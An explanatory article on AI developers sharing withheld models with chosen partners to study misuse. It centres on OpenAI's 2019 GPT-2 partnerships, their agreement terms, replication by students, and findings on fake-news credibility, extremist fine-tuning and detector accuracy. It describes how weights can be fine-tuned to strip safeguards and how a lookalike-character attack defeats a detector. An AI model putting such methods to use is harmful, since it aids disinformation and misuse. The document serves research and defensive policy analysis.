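# Sharing withheld AI models with selected partners to study misuse and defences

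## What it means to share a withheld model

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train a powerful model and share it with a small number of universities, companies or professional testers instead of releasing it to the public. A withheld model is one that its developer holds back from the public, for a time or indefinitely. The outside organisations that receive it under agreed terms are partners, and sharing it with them for stated purposes is partner access. Partners study how people could misuse the model and prepare defences. OpenAI shared GPT-2, a text generator, with four research groups in 2019, and in 2026 Anthropic gave chosen companies Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said it aimed to give defenders "a head start", a period in which partners have a capability that attackers and the public lack. The practice rests on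 the claim that this period makes everyone safer, including people who never get access.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a piece of code, into an output, such as an answer or a corrected version of that code. Developers train a model instead of writing its rules by hand. They feed a network of simple processing units a very large number of examples and adjust the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). These strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold most of what the model has learned.

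Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run and alter the model without the developer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives figures for a model that the company published. The model has about 117 billion parameters (the weights and some related numbers), stored in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on specialised chips, but running it takes only one such chip.

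Models are usually altered by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Developers use fine-tuning to build in safeguards, which are measures in or around a model for refusing, blocking or redirecting dangerous requests. Someone else who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those safeguards. Any filters the developer placed around the model also stop applying, because the new holder runs the model on a different machine.

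Websites that host models can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already stored elsewhere. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that releasing a corrected version also does little, because people who want to exploit a fault in the old version have good reason to keep it. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

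### The developer's dilemma

A developer can study some of the ways its model might be misused itself. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI worked from a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse a model, how, and what harm could result. It imagined a skilled, well-equipped attacker who wanted help with biological and chemical weapons or with hacking. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for both purposes, as such an attacker might, and concluded that even the altered versions stayed below the level of danger that its safety policy labels "High". It then released the weights, but a model that did not pass such a test would be a harder case.

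Withholding a model does not protect anyone from a similar model built by another developer. Mitigations (measures that reduce harm from misuse) are often difficult to build without access to the model. For example, a researcher who wants to detect machine-written text needs a large sample of the model's output. A company that maintains an operating system cannot fix vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) that only the new model can find until someone runs the model on its code. Meanwhile, attackers may get a similar capability by stealing it, building it, or waiting for a public model to catch up. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders preferential access to AI with hacking skills, uses the term "offensive overhang" for the exposure that builds up when defenders lack such access.

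Releasing the model to everybody would help attackers as well as defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis, argues that in software the attackers would gain more. A defender has to build and test a repair before shipping it, while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Because the defender's job has more steps, the same gain in AI capability shortens it by less. On this account, the outcome depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, and a developer can put defenders ahead by giving them the model first. The reasoning assumes that repairs are possible, so it applies less easily to misuse that no patch can stop, such as persuasive false text.

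### Between secrecy and public release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems whose weights, training data and code anyone can download. She treats who gets access as a separate question from the technical form of access. A developer can offer a model through a website or as a file, and can make either available to everyone or only to ten laboratories. A developer that decides to share a model only with selected partners therefore still has to choose the form of access.

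Sharing a withheld model with selected partners differs from staged release, though people often confuse the two. In a staged release, the developer makes every version public, starting with smaller or weaker ones and leaving time to study the effects before publishing stronger ones. OpenAI used both approaches with GPT-2 and named them separately, as "staged release and partnership-based model sharing". Usage has since become looser, and Bengio and colleagues apply "staged" to release to progressively larger groups, which would also cover some partner access. Developers can also lose control of either kind of schedule. In 2022, Stability AI planned a period of hosted use for its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but by Solaiman's account the weights leaked after 12 days.

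Partner access differs in purpose from an ordinary customer preview. A software company lets favoured customers try a product before launch to learn whether it works for them and, it hopes, to sell it to them. A partner receives a withheld model to find or reduce harm, and may have no interest in buying anything. The distinction is less clear when the partner is also a large customer. Partner access differs even more from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report faults in its products. Bounties usually cover products already in use and reward the discovery of defects, whereas much of the harm that partners study comes from a model working exactly as its makers intended.

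Verification programmes more closely resemble sharing a withheld model. In these ongoing schemes, organisations apply, pass a vetting process, and then get a model with fewer safeguards. *Asymmetry by Design* outlines one for security researchers, who would gain access to abilities such as writing working attacks while the developer monitors their use. The developer sets the criteria and waits for organisations to apply, instead of choosing partners itself.

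### Three forms of access

A developer shares a model most fully by giving the partner a copy of the weights. The partner can then run the model on its own machines, keep its data private, and repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model. The partner can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would. This is important for defensive research because a detector that recognises the original model's text may fail on a fine-tuned variant, and researchers need to make the variant to test this.

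Once a partner has a copy of the model, the developer can no more recall it than a published one, and a contract only allows the developer to penalise the partner after a leak. Solaiman considers restrictions on downloadable models unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see when someone lends a password or forwards a file. She still thinks the restrictions are worth something, since they make the model harder to spread. The partner's copy could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that even AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. A university server is unlikely to be more secure.

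With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and the partner sends it requests over the internet. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can still update filters, watch patterns of use, withdraw access or shut the system down. Seger and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "structured access" and recommend it as an alternative to publishing the weights of dangerous models.

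How much a partner can learn through hosted access depends heavily on the settings. The most limited arrangement gives it only a chat window. Broader access lets the partner's own software send thousands of requests, and some developers allow fine-tuning of the hosted model. However, the partner normally cannot examine the weights, and it depends on the developer to keep the same version running until the study ends. Hosting also poses a privacy risk to the partner, because it may expose prompts and outputs to the provider, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out. For a security company, those could include a client's source code and a list of its unrepaired flaws. Someone inside a partner organisation could still misuse a hosted model, although logs make misuse easier to notice.

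In the most restrictive form of sharing, the partner has no contact with the model. The developer runs it on request and passes on the outputs, perhaps a large sample of generated text for a detector or a report on weaknesses in the partner's own network. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a scheme in which the owner of a very capable system, possibly a government, would use it to stage mock attacks on other organisations and tell them the results. The partner sees only what the developer has chosen to generate, must make another request to follow up a surprising result, and cannot independently check that a sample is typical. The outputs can also be dangerous, because a list of unfixed software flaws is as useful to a thief as to the software's owner.

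### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security has long handled dangerous knowledge of this kind through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to issue a repair, and then publishes the details. It is difficult to decide how much time to give. Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, had for over a decade let the makers decide. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days, after which it publishes whether or not a repair exists. Of the 2,131 vulnerabilities it had counted under that rule by July 2025, it had published only 95 without a repair available to users.

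AI is now shortening the convention because secrecy delays attackers for less time than it used to. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days it had been allowing for users to install a repair, and would cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. She writes that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its repair almost at once.

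*Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares withheld models to undisclosed software flaws. The head start corresponds to the days before disclosure, and the defences that partners put in place correspond to the maker's repair. Keeping a flaw secret loses its value if an attacker finds it independently, just as withholding a model does if an excluded party gets a substitute, meaning another model, copy or tool that provides a comparable capability.

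The parallel is useful, but in some respects it makes partner access look better than it is. A report of a software flaw usually goes to the company or project able to fix it, but a model that can find flaws in everybody's software has no obvious recipient, so the developer must choose who gets access. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen such embargoes lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Partner access is the same kind of embargo. Project Zero also sets a deadline in advance and has rarely moved it, while the developer of a withheld model can set any deadline it likes, or none. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch of Anthropic's scheme that the company had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

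### What to ask of each case

The first question is who chose the partners and by what standard. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests two tests, how much society depends on an organisation and how securely the organisation could handle the model, and it expects the second to become stricter as models grow more capable. It also notes that schools and hospitals suffer daily ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, and that many defenders lack the staff to use advanced AI at all. The two tests, though sensible, may therefore leave out those who most need protection, unless the chosen partners' work reaches them through safer products. Solaiman objects more broadly that each decision about who gets access adds to the power of the few companies able to build such systems.

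The terms of access matter as much as who the partners are. A partner allowed only to use the model on its own software will learn different things from one allowed to attack the model, fine-tune it or compare it with rivals. The terms also determine whether a partner can publish an unwelcome result without the developer's permission. If it can't, outsiders may hear only the findings that suit the developer.

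The developer does not fully control the length of the head start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the best closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues estimate the gap at less than a year. Some repairs take about that long. Project Zero allowed 216 days to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

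Whether defences improve is the hardest question to answer, partly because the most readily available figures count discovered vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity ones, but users become safer only when someone writes a fix and they install it. Silvanovich treats the delay between those two steps, the "patch gap", as a problem in itself. A proper test would also need to estimate how many of the same vulnerabilities defenders would have fixed without the model, and check whether attackers turned to the organisations that had no access.

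## 2019: how OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four research groups

OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue a user's opening line word by word, and its best output read like human writing for a page or more. The model came in four sizes, and OpenAI at first released only the smallest. It published the other three one by one over the next nine months, and meanwhile gave four outside research groups access to versions that the public did not have.

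### Why OpenAI held the larger versions back

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI withheld the training data and training code as well as the weights. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers had the skill to rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

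Concern about GPT-2 had grown inside OpenAI for months. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral study, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, quotes a senior OpenAI employee under the name Cameron. Cameron remembered people urging OpenAI not to release GPT-2 before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model in an airport to generate false news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted samples to colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

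OpenAI had other reasons for withholding GPT-2 that depended little on how dangerous the model was. It wanted to break with the habit of publishing everything, because it thought the field should practise restraint before it had models that badly needed it. It also wanted to frame the discussion before a competitor released a similar model. In January 2019 Google researchers had written that a related system might be used to generate realistic long articles, and Cameron assumed that Google would release such a model in the ordinary way.

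OpenAI explained only in May that it meant to publish the whole family in steps:

| Date in 2019 | Size released to the public | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | A first report and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector of GPT-2's text |

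OpenAI's early posts gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In May, OpenAI released about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, which let anyone study the writing of the withheld versions.

### The May update and the four partners

Cameron told Shevlane that in April a colleague had pointed out how little research OpenAI had to guide its decision on when to release the larger models. In May OpenAI updated its February announcement to say that it was forming partnerships with universities, non-profits and industry laboratories "focused on increasing societal preparedness for large language models", and that it was sharing the two largest versions with them. It wanted partners to work on detecting the model's output, on measuring and reducing its biases, and on its potential for misuse. Their findings would also be "a key input" to its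 decisions about releasing the larger models. Partners therefore had some influence over how long their privileged access would last, because reassuring findings would lead OpenAI to release the models to everyone sooner.

OpenAI asked interested researchers to contact it through an online form, and in August it named four partners. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was exploring how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online. The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", inputs designed to reveal a model's biases, such as racial or gender stereotypes. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned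 the model on specialised material, and whether a detector made for one language model would work on another.

All four groups were at American academic institutions, although the May update had also mentioned non-profits and industry. OpenAI deliberately included people who were not computer scientists. An OpenAI policy employee whom Shevlane calls Robin said that AI researchers could help a good deal with detection, but that no one in the field knew how such a model might be used to topple governments in East Africa, so OpenAI needed experts on disinformation.

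None of the four groups ran a social network or an email service, and a detector would protect many people only if businesses like these used it. The partnerships could therefore produce knowledge about defences but had no direct way to put them in place. OpenAI did separately discuss GPT-2 with companies that disinformation campaigns might target.

Access varied between partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes two arrangements, which OpenAI used separately or together. In the first, the partner signed a legal agreement and received the model for its research. In the second, OpenAI kept the model and gave the partner a secure interface for drawing samples from the larger versions. The interface would suit a survey of how readers react to machine-written articles, but it would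 be of little use for testing detection after fine-tuning.

### The agreement, term by term

OpenAI called its contract a Software Access Agreement and published a version for other developers to adapt. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the licence was free of charge and covered internal research on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The partner could not transfer the licence or let anyone else use the model under a licence of its own.

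Each contract had an exhibit listing the partner's approved uses. This stopped a study of, say, reader credulity from turning into a project to write more persuasive propaganda. It also gave academics less flexibility, and research often becomes interesting when it departs from the plan. A bias researcher who noticed something odd about how easily the text could be detected would have had to go back to OpenAI before following it up.

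The partner could not give the model to third parties, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission. The ban on sharing the model limited the number of copies that could leak, but it also prevented colleagues at other universities from rerunning experiments to check the results. The rule on derivative works would presumably have covered a fine-tuned version of the model. It might also have covered a detector built from GPT-2, even though the public could benefit from a detector only if it was published.

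The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report on its main findings at the end of the evaluation period. These reports served the second aim of the partnerships, because OpenAI needed the findings for its release decisions before a journal could publish them. A group that started in May would have sent about six updates by the November release. The reports required little paperwork, but the partner had to show unfinished results to the company whose product it was assessing.

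The publication terms limited academic independence the most. A partner had to send OpenAI its manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and it could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The review guarded against papers that could serve as instructions for misuse, a real risk because one partner was studying how extremists might use the model. It also meant that researchers had to finish their papers a month before conference deadlines.

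OpenAI could formally veto a result only for safety reasons, not because it was embarrassing. But the two can be hard to separate. A finding that GPT-2 was easier to abuse than OpenAI had claimed would have both embarrassed the company and raised a plausible safety concern. The published summary includes no one other than OpenAI to judge whether an objection is really about safety, and no time limit for the company's answer.

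In the agreement, OpenAI promised only that it had the rights to the model, and it kept its own liability "significantly limited" while leaving the partner's unlimited. This gave a university a strong reason to guard the weights, since losing them would have exposed it to an open-ended claim. The same clause would make many universities' lawyers hesitate, and it poses a greater risk to a small college than to a rich one. Such clauses may help explain the "extensive negotiation" that Solaiman and colleagues report with prospective partners, some of whom apparently never joined.

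The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period. Either side could also end it with 30 days' notice, and a serious breach ended it if not corrected within 30 days of a written warning. OpenAI could withdraw permission from a partner it no longer trusted, but it could not take back the file. Partners risked losing permission to use the model halfway through a study, or before they could run an extra test for a reviewer. This risk ended for the GPT-2 partners in November, when the full model became public, but it would remain for partners studying a model that the developer never releases.

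### Three weaknesses that OpenAI named

Solaiman and colleagues' first concern about the method was that it would be hard to scale, because each agreement needed detailed discussion. They concluded that no standard approach to sharing models would fit everyone. They suggested vetting participants once and then letting them use several models under the same terms, as genomics researchers already do with sensitive data. Later verification programmes follow much the same idea.

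The second concern was security, because each additional partner is another place the model could be stolen or leaked from. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of losing its copy, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 8% with four partners and about 64% with fifty. A developer that adds partners to get more research done, or to treat people more fairly, therefore increases the risk that limiting access was meant to reduce. Hosted access weakens this trade-off because partners can use the model without holding a copy.

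The third concern was fairness. Powerful models were already expensive to train, and Solaiman and colleagues worried that private sharing could further harm researchers with little computing power. Unlike a well-funded laboratory, a poorer one that OpenAI turned away could not build its own GPT-2 and would have to wait. They also warned against conflicts of interest when models are shared commercially.

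### The people who rebuilt GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and there may have been others. It did not name the groups. It said the conversations were difficult because they involved talking candidly about private systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Most of the groups did not publicize their work, so the public learned about replication mainly from two student projects.

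Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He told Shevlane that the work took about 200 hours and that he had never used that type of model or the software before. In his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained at length about the confusing documentation. Google gave him the computing, which he estimated was worth $43,000, for free under a programme for researchers.

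OpenAI had no authority over Leahy, so it tried to persuade him. Jack Clark, its policy director, explained the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. He then spoke to a researcher called Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in California that studies how to build very advanced AI safely. Buck told him that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, and that the stronger reason to hold back was that the field needed a habit of caution before far more powerful systems arrived. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that habit, so he did not release the model, which later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

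By contrast, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put a 1.5-billion-parameter model online for anyone to download. They did so on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its second-largest version. By the usual measures, their model performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version and better than the second-largest. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy of delay depended on such models being hard to replicate, and they wanted other researchers to build on their model. They too had free computing from Google, worth about $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000.

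OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training text, so the Brown graduate students assembled a substitute called OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the dataset close to 500,000 times a month.

The Brown students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own version after failing to get access to OpenAI's. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights. Zellers's group then built a comparable model, Grover. OpenAI kept its list of partners short to slow the spread of the technology, but this also gave capable researchers who were not on the list a reason to build substitutes. Shevlane considers this one of the main weaknesses of OpenAI's approach.

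In September, a team at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy kept a model like the largest GPT-2 out of a malicious user's reach for about four to seven months. The partners' exclusive period lasted less than four months, from the May update to the Brown release. Solaiman and colleagues expected the delay to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills, and they knew that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

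### The charge of a publicity stunt, and OpenAI's reply

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers dismissed the exercise as a way of getting attention. OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists before the announcement, and scientists complained that reporters could try the model before they could. Shevlane thinks the suspicion was almost unavoidable, because a laboratory that calls its model dangerously new is also claiming credit for a breakthrough, and academics already felt that company laboratories took more than their share of credit.

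The critics also doubted that GPT-2 was much of an advance. One pointed to its perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, where it had improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a lower number is better. OpenAI reported a much larger improvement, from 99 to 8.6, on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage and needs to have followed the whole of it. LAMBADA is probably the more relevant test, because OpenAI was worried about long, coherent passages.

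Shevlane's interviews support part of the charge. OpenAI did want attention, and Cameron said that withholding the model was partly symbolic. The staff described wanting to change how the field publishes rather than to attract investors, but they were recalling their own motives and had reason to give the more flattering account. The interviews cannot establish whether commercial considerations also played a part.

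A more practical objection was that withholding the model hurt defenders. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for spotting text they had generated. Zellers regarded keeping such models from researchers as the biggest danger. Shevlane is less convinced that access leads so directly to protection, because websites would have to run the detectors, users would have to accept them, and text generators might eventually imitate people too closely for any detector to work. Even so, Shevlane agrees that a better way of letting outside researchers study GPT-2 would have strengthened the policy. OpenAI had been unwilling to trust many academic laboratories with a copy. It later eased this problem by hosting GPT-3, the next model, on its own computers.

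Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that delaying GPT-2's release did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Clark similarly replied to critics that if researchers ever build a machine with general intelligence, they will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that a field without such examples has to create them. Cameron told Shevlane more bluntly that the field had to begin changing its norms "when it will seem like a big joke" to be ready five years later.

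Defending the policy this way means conceding much of what the critics said about GPT-2 itself, and it also makes the policy hard to judge by what happened in 2019. Some other developers showed early signs of following OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company that publishes AI software, promised in May not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, considered the fake-news risk exaggerated but still kept to OpenAI's schedule, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. By November, larger models from other groups were already public, and OpenAI justified finishing its own schedule on the grounds that one complete test case would be valuable.

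Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that anyone could now train a model of the class OpenAI had tried to hold back, from scratch, for about $20. Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision and cited a traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent. The saying means here that a person may be right about what is coming and still have little chance of guessing when.

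## 2019: what the GPT-2 partners found and how it affected release

Two of OpenAI's four partners, Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre (CTEC), had results in time for its last release decision, in November 2019. Researchers from both co-authored OpenAI's report. OpenAI counted Cornell's result as a reason to publish the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. The results from CTEC and from OpenAI's own attempts to detect GPT-2's writing were more worrying.

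### How Cornell measured credibility

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of the group Politiwatch, studied whether readers believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. For their first surveys, in the summer of 2019, they gave the model the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest many times. They kept the versions with the fewest errors, as a propagandist with enough time could do. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the real one. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

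Those surveys used hand-picked stories, which hid the bad ones, so they showed little about how much the model's size mattered. In October, less than three weeks before the final release, Kreps and McCain ran another survey without hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of the same article, and a short program removed stray advertisements and newsletter notices. According to the appendix to their later journal article, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), they drew 200 of each 300 at random. About 200 people per version, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, each read a different story.

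Readers rated their story from 1 to 4 on how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total from 3–12 to a credibility score of 1–10, which amounts to subtracting 2. A reader who found a story somewhat believable (3), not very accurate (2) and very clear (4) gave it a score of 7.

The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI had published the 774-million version in August, so anyone could already use it to write fake news. Publishing the largest model would raise the available score by 0.19, compared with 0.65 for the previous step, although each step roughly doubled the number of parameters. OpenAI wrote in its November announcement that the result made it "more inclined to release" the model, because the last increase seemed low.

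### Did the small step justify release?

The survey was too small to show that the two largest models were equally convincing. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it to be with more respondents. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the results with 200 readers per model would be compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, and 0.6 is nearly as big as the earlier step.

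A propagandist also cares less about the average story than about the best ones. The largest model received a perfect 10 from 19 readers and a 9 from another 19, compared with 14 of each for the 774-million version. Chance could explain a gap of 38 to 28 in samples this small, but Solaiman and colleagues took the survey to mean that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best output. That advantage would help someone who generates a hundred stories and posts the best five. OpenAI's argument from the average therefore applies better to spam that nobody reads before sending than to planned disinformation.

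The comparison also depended on what OpenAI had already released. The October survey found a large increase between the 355-million and 774-million versions, but OpenAI had released the larger one two months earlier. A developer that compares each model only with the last one it published may find every increase acceptable and never consider the total, which in this case was 0.84 points.

All the stories continued the same sentence on one subject, and nobody in the October survey read a real article for comparison. The score of 6.91 therefore doesn't measure how close GPT-2 came to matching a human journalist.

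The readers' comments may be more informative than their average scores. Many said they could not follow the story, and several suspected fake news, but none indicated that a machine might have written it. This was in 2019, before text generators became everyday products. One reader noticed that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. People who spotted mistakes or missing sources often called the story credible anyway because it sounded plausible. Solaiman and colleagues think the scores differed so little between models because the larger ones improved most on accuracy, while readers cared more about believability.

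Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, added an experiment on immigration stories and found that they did little to change readers' views on policy. A warning above the text made readers trust a story less but did not affect their views on a border wall. If false stories rarely change minds, a credibility score overstates the danger. But Kreps and McCain argued in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that Russian propagandists in 2016 wanted to entrench opinions, not change them, and that a flood of machine-written noise could make citizens stop listening altogether. In a longer report for Brookings (2020), Kreps warned that messages tailored to each reader could reach people across the political spectrum, whereas older propaganda aimed at the median voter.

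The journal article discloses that OpenAI gave early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage, the third author. Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds. The authors published the data and code, so others can check the calculations. However, OpenAI was involved in both the study and the release decision it informed.

### CTEC's extremist models

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at CTEC argued that extremists may care less about inventing news than about flooding comment sections and forums with their own views, which can attract recruits and signal to existing members. Writing such posts takes people and time, but a language model could produce these posts in bulk.

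The team collected manifestos, speeches and other political writing from four ideologies: white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, then used each copy to generate about 50 texts from the same opening words and several dozen more without any opening.

Ideology is hard to score directly, so the researchers measured vocabulary. One method picked out words that were common in one set of texts and rare in the others. Another sorted all the texts into four topics by the words they used. Each copy of the model had learned the characteristic terms of its sources, and the texts separated fairly cleanly by ideology, although one of the sorting methods produced no recognisable far-right topic. The copies also made odd mistakes. The far-right copy generated several lines of argument for the opposite side, apparently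 because a manifesto in its training data had set out opposing arguments in order to rebut them.

CTEC had shown that fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 would use extremists' vocabulary and stay mostly on message. OpenAI summed this up in November as showing that extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse. CTEC had not shown whether the texts would persuade anybody. It still planned to survey experts and ordinary readers about them and to have linguists look for telltale signs. In 2020 it also tested GPT-3.

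### Why 95% accuracy was too low

OpenAI did most of the detection work itself. In May it published a simple detector that looked at which words and word pairs a text contained. On a test set split evenly between human and machine text, where guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. In November OpenAI released a better detector, built by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy.

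The detector's accuracy depended on how the text was produced. GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the user sets a rule for choosing among them. OpenAI trained one version of the detector on text in which GPT-2 chose only from its 40 most likely words. That version scored 99% on similar text, but about 50% when GPT-2 could choose from its whole vocabulary. A version trained on text produced with a more varied rule scored between 94% and 97% for every model size and rule that OpenAI tried. Accuracy also depended on length, passing 90% only at around 70 words, which is more than many social media posts contain.

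In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because most text online in 2019 was written by humans, unlike the text in the test. On a website with a million posts, of which 1% (10,000) are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts. It would also flag 5% of the 990,000 human posts, or 49,500. Only 16% of the 59,000 flagged posts would be machine-written, and the other 84% would be real users' posts, wrongly flagged.

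| Share of posts that are machine-written | Flags that are correct at 95% accuracy | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in OpenAI's test) | 95% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 91% |

CTEC ran its extremist texts through the online detector built on Grover, the University of Washington's text generator, which had never been trained on them. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught, though CTEC's sample was small. But the detector hardly ever mislabelled human writing. CTEC therefore argued that experts could reasonably suspect the use of a language model if the detector flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a particular network.

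This works only if false alarms are much rarer than that. Suppose a network publishes 1,000 posts and the detector flags 15. If the detector wrongly flags one human post in a thousand, a network of real people would produce about one flag, so 15 would be strong evidence. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, real people would produce about ten, and 15 would be weak evidence. A small sample cannot distinguish between those two error rates.

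Solaiman and colleagues concluded that websites would need to combine detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an IP address. Large platforms already used such signals against human propagandists. Collecting them requires no access to the language model, so the partnerships contributed little to this defence.

Outsiders used the detector that OpenAI released. *Tortured phrases* (2021), an investigation of strangely worded scientific papers, applied it to journal abstracts and found that it also marked automatically translated text as fake. A high score therefore did not prove that GPT-2 had written a text or that anyone meant to deceive.

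In 2026 detectors can still fail when someone disguises a text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a RoBERTa detector separated human from machine writing perfectly in ordinary tests on five kinds of text, but fell to 59% under an attack that swaps letters for lookalike characters.

### What came from Texas and Oregon

*Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, 2022) studies detection after fine-tuning, which was also the topic of the University of Texas's partnership with OpenAI. Most of the paper's authors were at the university. The paper probably grew out of the partnership, because OpenAI's 2019 report thanks one of them, Ravi Srinivasan.

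They imagined an adversary who fine-tunes GPT-2 on scientific abstracts, mostly biomedical, and then generates fakes. The defender cannot see the adversary's model, so they build a stand-in, train a detector on its output, and adjust the detector using a few real examples labelled by an expert. Without labelled examples, accuracy never rose above 67%, even when the stand-in also generated biomedical text. A hundred labelled examples raised it to as much as 89%, and to 91% if the detector had first been trained on a wide range of scientific text. When the stand-in was trained on physics papers, the defender needed about 500 labelled examples to do as well.

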